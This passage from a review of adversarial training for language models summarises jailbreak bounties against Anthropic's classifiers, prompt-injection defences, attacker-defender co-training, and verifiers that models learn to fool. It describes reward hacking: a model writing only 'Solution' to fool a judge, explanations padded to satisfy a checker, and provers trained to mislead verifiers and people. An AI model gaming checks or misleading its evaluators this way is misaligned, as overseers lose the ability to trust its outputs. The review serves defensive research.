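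Anthropic invited people to attack a prototype by finding a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours without finding one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computation to be practical.

A revised version raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by only 0.38 percentage points over the unguarded model and used 23.7% more computation. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then let the public try to jailbreak it for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers did not change during that week, so this tested a fixed defence against human attackers who could adapt.

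Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 4.4% figure was little help in predicting this result because it is calculated from individual prompts in a fixed collection, while the public test depended on the best strategy anyone could find.

The strict definition of success also makes the defence look stronger. Of the nearly 14,000 people who tried, at least 339 got an answer to at least one question. If one answer were enough to do harm, the classifiers would have failed hundreds of times. Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because someone trying to build a weapon would need answers to many questions.

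In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested three successors against human attackers. An "exchange classifier" judges each response together with its prompt. A two-stage system screens every exchange with a classifier that uses little compute and sends suspicious ones to a better classifier. The final system uses Claude's internal activity for the first screening. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

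| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The trend is encouraging, but one vulnerability is too few to establish the final system's rate. At the earlier classifiers' rate, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities, so the lower count could be partly luck. The rewards and questions also changed between some of the tests.

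No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on the final system without finding one. An attacker might still find one, given the experts' success against the earlier two-stage system.

The reduction in false alarms is clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, in a month of real traffic, the final system refused 0.05% of harmless requests and used about 1% more computation than an unguarded model. Anthropic therefore achieved at least similar robustness to the prototype's, with far fewer false alarms. However, these classifiers cover only a few dangerous subjects, which most users never ask about. Filtering injections is harder, because the same instruction to forward an email may come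 from the user or from an attacker.

### How realistic are the attackers?

Developers could object, with some justification, that the tests by Zhan and colleagues assume attackers with unlimited time and knowledge, since their attacker could see inside every model. The objection is much weaker against the other tests. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, half of the successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro needed no more than 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence. The attackers in *Adaptive Adversaries* had 15 attempts and saw only the defender's replies and their own scores.

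A limit on attackers' feedback may be more realistic than a limit on their money. Someone who plants instructions on a web page may never learn whether an agent obeyed them, and the attackers that Jain and colleagues deprived of feedback never succeeded. Anthropic similarly notes that a program in its public test immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to try the instructions to find out.

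But attackers can often get feedback by practising on their own accounts. In the replay experiment, a saved attack worked again on the same model two times in three, so an attacker could develop one in private and then use it on a victim. Providers can make this harder by watching for accounts that repeatedly trigger their filters. In one of Jain and colleagues' experiments, giving the defender a memory of earlier attempts reduced the attackers' success rate from 57% to 31%.

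### Does it help to make attacks more expensive?

A defence that eventually fails may still stop attackers who give up early. The human competition run by Nasr and colleagues included one task with and without MELON, a defence that reruns the agent without the user's request and compares the actions from the two runs. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. At those rates, an attacker would need about 250 submissions per success instead of nine. But against GPT-5 with little reasoning, the success rate was slightly higher with MELON, at 2.4% compared with 1.9% without it.

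Anthropic's classifiers took even more effort to jailbreak. Testers found four universal jailbreaks against the earlier version, which by their own estimates took an average of 27 hours each. The only one found against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. That is a meaningful obstacle for one person, though a single jailbreak is weak evidence of the average time needed.

Other defences added few queries to an attacker's search. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries in a successful search rose from 13 with no defence to 46 with PIGuard, a small increase for an automated attacker. Google's retraining didn't consistently raise the number of queries either. The best tree-search attack through the calendar took 4,320 queries to find for Gemini 2.0 and 2,160 for Gemini 2.5.

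The value of making attacks take more work to develop also depends on how often the attacker can reuse them. Shi and colleagues worry most about attacks that work in many situations, because an attacker can develop one and send it to thousands of people. Even 100 hours of work is then very little per victim. If the developers find out about the attack, they can make the attacker start again by repairing the system. In Go, starting again took far more computation than the repair.

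### Restricting what an agent can do

A defence built into a system's design doesn't have to recognise attacks. For example, the agent can plan its actions from the user's request before it reads any untrusted text. If the request is to summarise some emails, the plan might be to fetch them, summarise them and show the result. An email can't then add a step that forwards the emails to a stranger, however persuasive it is. CaMeL, a system of this general kind, treats the language model itself as untrusted.

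Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their tests because the attacks were certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Their twelve results therefore don't show that every kind of defence fails. But the researchers point out that such systems suit a limited range of tasks. An agent can't plan everything in advance if the user asks it to follow whatever instructions are in today's email from the office.

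A fixed plan also doesn't stop planted text from making the summary false. This gap is serious because models already resist attempts to make them give false answers less well than attempts to make them take harmful actions. In *BrowseSafe++*, attackers trying only to change what Sonnet 5 told the user succeeded on 41% of tasks, compared with 8% when they needed it to change something in an application. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 81% and 29%.

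Other designs let the agent choose its actions but check each one against fixed rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing CaMeL and the open-source action-control system Progent against attackers who know the rules. It leaves open whether such defences would keep attack success near zero under a strong adaptive attack. The tests would also measure how much ordinary work the agent can still do and how often it asks the user for approval. Some attacks would target the user, because an approval rule gives no protection if an attacker can persuade the user to approve the action.

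## Language models trained against another model as opponent

Most of the defences in the previous section trained on attacks collected beforehand. A language model can instead play the opponent during training and respond to what the defender writes. If that model is frozen, it is still a scripted opponent, although far more varied than a file of recorded attacks.

### Keeping a client's secrets

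The most favourable evidence of transfer comes from training against a frozen model. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to deal with other parties on a user's behalf. In one case, the user is disputing errors in a credit report and needs them corrected within two weeks for a mortgage application. The other side asks what outcome the user wants and whether there is a timeframe. A good reply moves the dispute forward without revealing the deadline, which the other side could use as leverage.

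Each case comes with a list of private facts, and each fact $i$ has a weight $w_i$ of 1, 2 or 3 for how harmful its disclosure would be. After the agent replies, a second model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays the other party. It sees the conversation but not the list, guesses what it can about the user and writes the next message. A third model, the judge, then scores how far each fact was exposed, from $s_i = 0$ to $s_i = 1$. The leakage is

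$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

A reply that fully exposes a fact of weight 3 and protects two facts of weight 1 has a leakage of 60%. The judge also scores how useful the reply was to the user, $U$, and the agent's reward is

$$R = U - 0.5L.$$

An agent that reveals nothing and achieves nothing therefore gets no reward. Training compared eight replies for each case and made the better ones more likely, but it did not update the opponent.

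Huang and colleagues then replaced the opponent with Claude Haiku 4.5, which had played no part in training these agents.

| Agent | Opponent | Leakage before training | Leakage after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5 (used in training) | 57.7% | 14.3% | 43.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | Claude Haiku 4.5 (new) | 54.1% | 16.6% | 37.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5 (used in training) | 37.0% | 3.7% | 33.4 points |
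| Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 (new) | 33.5% | 6.0% | 27.5 points |

The agents kept 86.5% and 82.5% of their gains. Their leakage was only about 2 points higher against Haiku than against the training opponent, but Haiku was the weaker opponent, since the untrained agents leaked about 3.5 points less to it. Allowing for that, facing an unfamiliar opponent raised each agent's leakage by about 6 points.

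The agents achieved this while still engaging. Averaged over three training runs, Qwen3-4B's usefulness score rose from 52.5% to 59.5%, and fewer than 2% of its replies protected the user by failing to engage.

### What the change of opponent tested

The test was narrow because the other party's question is part of the case, and the agent answers it before the opponent model does anything. Switching to Haiku therefore changed which model read the reply, but not what the agent was asked. The agents' replies evidently contain little that a second model can use, but a new opponent that chose its own questions might do better.

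Haiku served as a scripted opponent that the agents had not seen before, and nobody trained it or any other attacker against the finished agents. The adaptation loss is therefore unknown. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and note that their opponents never rephrased a refused question or pieced together partial answers over several turns. Even the training opponent missed many private facts in any one attempt. It recovered between 432 and 477 at each of four levels of randomness, but 601 different facts across all four.

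The reverse swap was less encouraging. Huang and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-4B against Haiku and tested it against Qwen3.5. This copy's leakage was 37.3%, compared with an average of 19.0% for the copies trained against Qwen3.5 itself. Haiku may have been a poorer training partner, and without this copy's score against Haiku, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from facing a new opponent.

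Training against an opponent did help. When the judge instead checked replies directly against the list of private facts during training, the resulting agent had a leak rate of 41.6%. It had learned not to state the facts outright, but it still hinted at them.

### How co-training works

Co-training lets the opponent learn as well. One reason to train the opponent is that a defender soon has little left to learn from a fixed set of attacks. In *CoDeL* (2026), the success rate of a fixed set of prompt injections fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds of training.

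Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use one model in both roles. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker receives a plain request, which may be harmful or harmless, and rewrites it. It tries to make a harmful request look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious, without changing what the request is for.
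2. The defender answers.
3. A judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.
4. Training updates the model on its results in both roles.

The defender gains points for giving harmless answers, refusing harmful requests, and complying with harmless ones. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's, plus a bonus for preserving the intent of the original request. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win every round by refusing everything.

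Liu and colleagues prove that if this game reaches an equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. Suppose one prompt drew an unsafe answer, which scores −1. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's average to −1. The defender could then do better by always refusing, which scores at least 0, so the pair was not in equilibrium. The proof covers only the equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues point out, and real training may stop far short of it. KataGo's self-play had a similar theoretical guarantee, but the program was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack. "Safe" also means only that the judge considers the answer safe.

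*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses separate attacker and defender models and updates them in turn, ten steps at a time. The attacker's reward depends on how fully the defender's answer serves the harmful goal, and on whether the attacker's own prompt is coherent and keeps to that goal. The defender earns the opposite of the attacker's score for the answer on harmful requests, and a helpfulness score on harmless ones. The attacker trains alone first because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, and the defender would otherwise quickly dominate.

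*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) gives two arguments for this separation of roles and rewards. First, writing harmful attacks when prompted makes a model unsafe as a defender. Second, if the rewards are exact opposites, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer. Paulus and colleagues therefore reward the attacker only when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one.

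### Keeping the attacks varied

Language-model attackers can settle on a single tactic, as the Go attackers did. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86.3% of its attacks embedded the request in a detailed scenario. When the defender learned too, the most common tactic made up only 29.8% of attacks. A tactic stops working once the defender has learned to handle it, so the attacker has to find others.

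However, a learning defender doesn't always prevent the collapse. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker settled on a narrow set of framings even though its opponent kept changing. They tried two methods to keep its word choice more random, but the wording varied more than the strategy. They suggest rewarding the attacker for strategies it hasn't used before.

### Fixed prompts compared with co-training

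Liu and colleagues compared co-training with training on a fixed set of prompts. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of their five models. Both trained versions also had ordinary conversations in their training data. The first four rows show attack success rates, and the next two show the share of harmless requests the model answered.

| Test | Original model | Fixed prompts | Co-training |
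|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Do Anything Now | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Harmless, XSTest | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| Conversation quality (AlpacaEval) | 36.9 | 35.5 | 38.1 |

Co-training helped most on WildJailbreak, where it lowered the attack success rate by another 13 points. It didn't help against Do Anything Now, a family of jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. The same was true of three of the other four models.

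This comparison probably overstates the benefit of co-training. The fixed set contained only plain requests, while in co-training the attacker disguised half of the requests. The co-trained model may have done better on disguised requests because it had seen some in training, whether or not the attacker was learning. A fairer baseline would be a model trained on a fixed set of prompts recorded from the finished attacker.

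*DARWIN* (2026) compares ways of training a filter to screen for unsafe content, with the same budget and number of training examples for each method. The filter trained on the finished attacker's recorded output caught 89.6% of unsafe content, averaged over nine benchmarks. Filters trained against live attackers with a fixed list of strategies caught 90.3% and 92.5%, and the co-trained filter caught 95.0%. Compared with training on recorded output, co-training cut the share of unsafe content that got through from 10.4% to 5.0%. These figures don't count false alarms.

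All four attack tests in the table use unseen scripts. The HarmBench attacks, for example, are saved prompts that other researchers generated against 22 other models, and the Android malware experiments showed how much weaker a replayed attack can be.

Liu and colleagues also ran three programs that search for a jailbreak against each particular model. On the 14-billion-parameter model, co-training cut PAIR's success rate from 21.8% to 10.8% and AutoDAN's from 17.0% to 10.5%. The third program, X-Teaming, spreads an attack over several turns of conversation. It succeeded on 76% of 50 harmful tasks before co-training and 66% after, a difference of only five tasks.

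These programs are adaptive attackers, but Liu and colleagues compared the co-trained models only with the originals. Their results therefore don't show whether co-training protects against an adaptive attacker better than training on fixed prompts does. They also didn't test the finished model against a new attacker trained against it.

### Different ways of co-training

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their defenders with those from the two earlier projects. Every defender in the table started as Qwen2.5-7B, and the last two differ only in the size of the attacker they trained against.

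| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, smaller attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
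| Bullwinkel and colleagues, larger attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

The second row may understate how well Liu and colleagues' defender performs. They report 22.2% on Do Anything Now and 96.0% on XSTest for their own version. The two papers' results for the original model are nearly the same, so their co-trained models were probably different versions.

Training against the larger attacker made the defender safer, but also raised the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests it failed to answer from 4.4% to 11.2%. Some of the extra safety may therefore come from a greater readiness to refuse anything suspicious. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the narrow range of attacks in training may explain the weak results on Do Anything Now.

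The comparison includes no defender trained on fixed attacks, so it can't show what co-training adds. All the defender tests used unseen scripts, and the researchers report no new attacker trained against a finished defender. They had the means to train one, since their best attacker, trained alone against GPT-4.1, succeeded at least 90% of the time against that model and 82% to 93% of the time against three models it hadn't been trained against.

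### An attacker trained against the finished defender

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) came closest to a fresh-attacker test in *CoER*, where they trained agents to resist indirect prompt injections. They compared a defender trained on fixed attack templates with several co-trained ones. The adaptive attacker could revise its injections during a task, but it was the same frozen model for every defender.

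| Defender's training | Fixed attacks succeeding | Adaptive attacks succeeding | Tasks completed safely under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Fixed templates | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Co-training | 4.6% | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Co-training with stored opponents | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, then demonstrations | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Here the baseline had trained on real attacks, and co-training improved on it by only 3 points, or 5 when both sides also faced stored copies of earlier opponents. The last step produced a much larger gain. Zhang and colleagues had two stronger models carry out tasks while the stored attackers tried to mislead them, then trained the defender to imitate only the runs in which the task succeeded and the attack failed. The attackers were perhaps more valuable as a source of hard examples than as training opponents, although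 starting from a co-trained defender also helped.

They then froze the final defender and continued training an attacker against it, and the attacker's success rate never exceeded 0.59%. This is much stronger evidence than another benchmark would be, but the attacker came from the same co-training process and may have kept the attack patterns it learned there. It also started with almost no successes to learn from, the same difficulty that stopped the chess attacker of Timbers and colleagues. An attacker built by a different method, or trained first on weaker versions of the defender, would be a harder test.

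### Robustness bought with refusals

Liu and colleagues co-trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B without the private reasoning that their models normally write before answering. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it only 2.4% of the time, but it answered just 52.8% of the harmless requests in the same collection. A co-trained version that used private reasoning and also practiced on ordinary conversations answered 93.6% of harmless requests, and attacks against it succeeded 21.4% of the time. With training on fixed prompts, the model answered 94.1% of harmless requests and attacks succeeded 25.9% of the time. For this model, co-training therefore lowered the attack success rate by 4.5 percentage points and increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.5 points.

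The trade-off was worse for a copy of Llama from which other developers had removed the built-in refusals. Compared with fixed prompts, co-training lowered the attack success rate from 43.2% to 24.0%, but it also lowered the share of harmless requests answered from 89.4% to 80.6%.

Practice on ordinary conversations has a drawback too. Removing it lowered the co-trained 14-billion-parameter model's conversation score from 36.9 to 21.0, but also cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 37.2% to 27.2%. Both kinds of training weakened some skills. On a test of following detailed instructions, the same model scored 80.4% before either, 74.6% after training on fixed prompts and 74.3% after co-training, with conversation practice included in both.

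Refusal rates on these benchmarks probably overstate the inconvenience to most users, because the harmless requests are written to look dangerous. Security researchers, doctors and others whose work regularly involves such requests would notice the refusals more.

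## Verifiers trained against models that try to mislead them

*Auditron* (2026), a hackathon project, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to catch cheats in a simulated auction. In each round, four or five suppliers bid to make parts for a bridge, and some save money by building parts weaker than the contract requires. The auditor sees the bids, past winners and past failures, but never the strength of a part. It recommends a supplier to the buyer and flags any it suspects. A low bid is weak evidence of cheating, because some suppliers have lower costs. The simulation reshuffles the suppliers' personalities, such as honest, shrewd or dishonest, for every game of 50 rounds so that the auditor can't memorise who cheats.

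In Team Proton a thon's *The Auditor Learns to Spot Fraud*, the auditor's detection rate rose from 24% to 91% and its false alarms fell from 8% to 0% between the first and second halves of one evaluation game. These figures don't show what training achieved, because the auditor had a longer record to work from in the second half and an untrained model might have improved too.

It is also unclear whether the cheating suppliers could learn. Team Proton a thon says the suppliers, buyer and auditor all adapt to one another. But according to *Auditron*, one base model plays every role under different instructions, and the suppliers' personalities are fixed. A supplier that changes its bids after being flagged may still be following a script. The team reports no test in which a new supplier was trained against the finished auditor.

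Part of the auditor's reward came from a simple program that checked whether its explanations mentioned particular suppliers, prices and failures. The first published explanation has 27 words and the last has 99, but the last treats failed parts as a sign of reliability and names a supplier as the lowest bidder when two others had bid less. Six published examples are too few to show that the auditor had learned to satisfy the program instead of reasoning better, but this is a common result of training against a fixed checker.

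### Rising scores and falling quality

Many developers train language models with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. The reward model usually stays frozen while the language model trains against it. Training reinforces responses that the reward model scores highly, including ones that exploit its mistakes, so the language model acts as an adaptive attacker even though nobody tells it to mislead.

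Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its score as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and trained smaller reward models on the labels. When they trained a language model against one of the smaller models, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell.

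The true reward depended on how far the language model had moved from its starting point. The usual measure of this distance is the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities of response $y$ before and after training. It starts at zero and grows as the model comes to favour responses it would once have given rarely. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the formula for reinforcement learning is

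$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ controls how quickly the true reward rises, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the gains wear off. As an illustration, take $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.2$ and natural logarithms:

| KL divergence | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.29 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.39 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.02 |

True reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, or about 7.4. At a KL divergence of 400, the language model is hardly better than when it started, although the reward model scores it higher than ever. If $\beta$ were 0.15, the peak true reward would double to about 3.0 and occur at a KL divergence of about 400. In the experiments, larger reward models had about the same $\alpha$ but a smaller $\beta$, so the language model could train against them for longer before its true reward fell.

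Random error in the reward model can't fully explain the fall. If the model's score were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, the true reward would rise by half a point on average for every point gained on the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that there must be another cause. One possible cause is that the reward model consistently overrates certain unusual responses, which training would then make more common.

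They also tried penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the true reward at a given distance from that starting point, though they warn this may depend on the training settings.

Later work extended the formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. With $M$ comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

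$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. Extra data helps slowly because this threshold is logarithmic. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

The proof assumes that developers choose the comparisons in advance, without knowing anything about the rewards. It therefore doesn't cover adversarial training, in which developers look for the checker's current mistakes and collect new comparisons on those cases.

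### Why accuracy on a fixed test can mislead

If a maths problem has a known answer, the checker only has to decide whether a response matches it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested programs that compare answers by fixed rules. When these programs accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time. But they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, often because they were written in a different form, such as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours".

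Language models can recognise more of these equivalent answers, so the researchers used a small one to recheck answers the rules had rejected. They also fine-tuned a copy of it on labelled examples. On a fixed test, fine-tuning raised the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers that were accepted from 49% to 62%.

The order reversed when another model was trained against these verifiers. That model averaged 57.3% on maths benchmarks with the original verifier and 55.6% with the fine-tuned one, barely better than the 55.0% with rules alone. It had learned to produce patterns that the fine-tuned verifier wrongly accepted. Verifiers that gave a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool, and a training run with one of them showed no sign of the problem.

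*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme case. A model in training stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution", because its judge, a 72-billion-parameter language model, kept marking them correct even though the judge was given the right answer each time.

The researchers then trained new judges on 180,000 examples, including 20,000 opening sentences cut from longer solutions and labelled as wrong. The new judges accepted almost none of ten empty answers, such as a lone colon, that weren't in their training data, so the training transferred well to unseen scripts. But the ten answers were fixed, so this test couldn't measure the adaptation loss.

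### Prover-verifier games

A verifier can instead train against a model whose task is to mislead it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a game between a limited but trusted verifier and a more powerful, untrusted prover. The verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover tries to make the verifier answer "yes" whether or not that is correct.

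A good verifier is *complete*, meaning that some prover can convince it whenever the right answer is "yes", and *sound*, meaning that no prover can convince it when the right answer is "no".

The theory works if the verifier commits to its rule before the prover commits to a strategy and before the verifier sees the particular question. The verifier can then choose a rule that accepts only evidence it can check, and the prover's best response is to supply real evidence whenever it exists. If the prover had to commit first, the verifier could learn to read any information in its messages, so the prover would do best to send uninformative messages.

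In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a plus sign in a small image was blue. It could see only part of the image, and the prover sent it a location to look at. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and optimised the prover against it. In a second attack, they optimised the messages directly, without a prover.

At least 99% of the verifier's "yes" answers were still correct under both attacks. Another verifier had trained with a fully cooperative prover, so it had never needed to check the prover's claims, and none of its "yes" answers were correct under either attack.

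Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to written solutions of grade-school maths problems. The prover and verifier were both from the GPT-4 family, but the main verifier had only about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round has three steps:

1. Train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
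2. Freeze the verifier and train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns most for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. In the misleading role, it earns most for incorrect solutions that the verifier rates highly.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, return both models to their starting state and begin the next round.

The verifier used the known answers to learn which convincing solutions were wrong. With each round, the misleading prover needed more training to find errors the verifier would accept.

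That trend might have been a side effect of one model playing both roles. Kirchner and colleagues therefore also ran a fresh-attacker test, in which they trained separate attackers only to mislead, using three different reward rules. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted every attack for 8,000 training steps in every round except the first, when they had seen only ordinary mistakes. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round four.

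Under two of the reward rules, an attack counted as successful only if at least 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and the verifier rated them as highly, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. An attacker that fooled the verifier on one problem in five could therefore have counted as a failure. The researchers acknowledge that their attacks were far from complete.

The size gap between the models also affected training. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, possibly because the prover could more easily predict its mistakes. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable. Different settings might have helped in both cases.

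### Whether people could check the solutions

The verifier was partly a stand-in for people, who may one day have to check the work of models more capable than themselves. Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected almost 16,000 judgements. The contractors became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, they judged its solutions as accurately as the starting model's, although the trained prover solved many more problems.

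When a prover was trained only to get the right answer, as in ordinary training, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

People seem to have become worse at spotting the misleading prover's errors. In early rounds, its solutions often rambled or contained several obvious mistakes. A later solution, to a problem about two people painting their apartment, is sensible except that it divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its answer is four gallons of paint instead of three.

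The evidence for this decline is weak because it comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could have lowered their accuracy, and practice could have hidden part of a larger decline. If the decline is real, it is a serious drawback, because training that makes a verifier harder to fool also produces a model better at fooling people.

The helpful prover gave up some accuracy for clarity, improving about half as much as a model trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report final accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correct answers.

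Kim and Lee reduced this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver is trained only to find correct answers, and a translator then rewrites each solution in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer. In their experiments with smaller models, the solver got 57.0% of problems right, and 56.9% were still right after translation. A prover trained in the ordinary game got 22.3% right, though Kim and Lee note that it couldn't reason privately before writing its proof, which may also have lowered its score. The translator's solutions became shorter and better structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could check them more accurately.

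### Reward models retrained on attacks

Most reward models judge responses that have no single correct answer, so an attacker needs another way to tell which high-scoring responses are bad. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used disagreement with a second reward model. If $R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ the second model's score, their attacker earns

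$$R_1 - \lambda R_2$$

whenever $R_1$ exceeds a threshold, with $\lambda$ usually above 1. It therefore looks for responses that the target rates highly and the second model rates very badly.

The researchers attacked three leading reward models and asked people to compare each attack with an ordinary response. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the response that people thought was worse. For comparison, it includes a language model trained for too long against the same reward model.

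| Reward model | Language model trained too long | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 79% |

Each reward model had its own weakness. One gave high scores to responses that repeated the question, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

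To make a reward model harder to fool, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 attacks to its training data, each paired with a better ordinary response, and retrained it from scratch. After two rounds, new attacks made by the same method no longer worked. This is encouraging, but the attack method can't find a bad response that both reward models rate highly.

Ordinary language-model training provided a second test of the hardened reward models, because it optimizes for high scores rather than disagreement. Language models trained against them stayed better than their starting versions for two to three times as many steps as usual. Their best quality improved only slightly, so hardening mainly delayed the decline. Hardening also tripled total computation, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

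A fixed test would have missed most of this benefit. On RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, the hardened model scored 84.0% and the ordinary one 83.3%.

Adding far more than 1,000 attacks made the results worse. The researchers suspect that the attacks were too similar, a problem that also affected some attackers co-trained with language-model defenders. A varied population of opponents might help, as it did when propaganda detectors faced fresh attackers, but the researchers trained only one kind of attacker.

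*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combined several methods of adversarial training. Language models trained against the resulting reward models stayed closer to their starting points, and another language model preferred their responses. Stronger adversarial training did not increase that preference further by a statistically significant amount.

### Checking answers and judging conduct

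*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows that training against an inexact verifier can make a model worse. The model had to explain decisions by naming the features that settled them. Training with an exact verifier raised its true score from 0.731 to 0.871. The researchers also trained the same starting model against a weaker verifier. This one rewarded the model for naming enough features to settle the decision but didn't penalise unnecessary ones. The model learned to name too many, in one case eight when only three mattered. The weaker verifier scored it at 0.940, but its true score fell to 0.667.

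In the maths games, exact checking against known answers also supplies training data, because every wrong solution that fools the verifier becomes a correctly labelled example. *SPC* (2025) creates such examples by having one model plant a subtle error in a single step of a solution for a critic to find. Labels for judgements of conduct are rarely this reliable.

Medical advice and open-ended science questions are intermediate cases. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models trained on such questions with a grader that marked each answer against a list of criteria. The better of two graders agreed with a panel of reference models 92% of the time. Its scores and the panel's rose together during training, but the panel rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria that the grader had newly credited. That share didn't grow, so the better grader limited the gaming but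 didn't end it.
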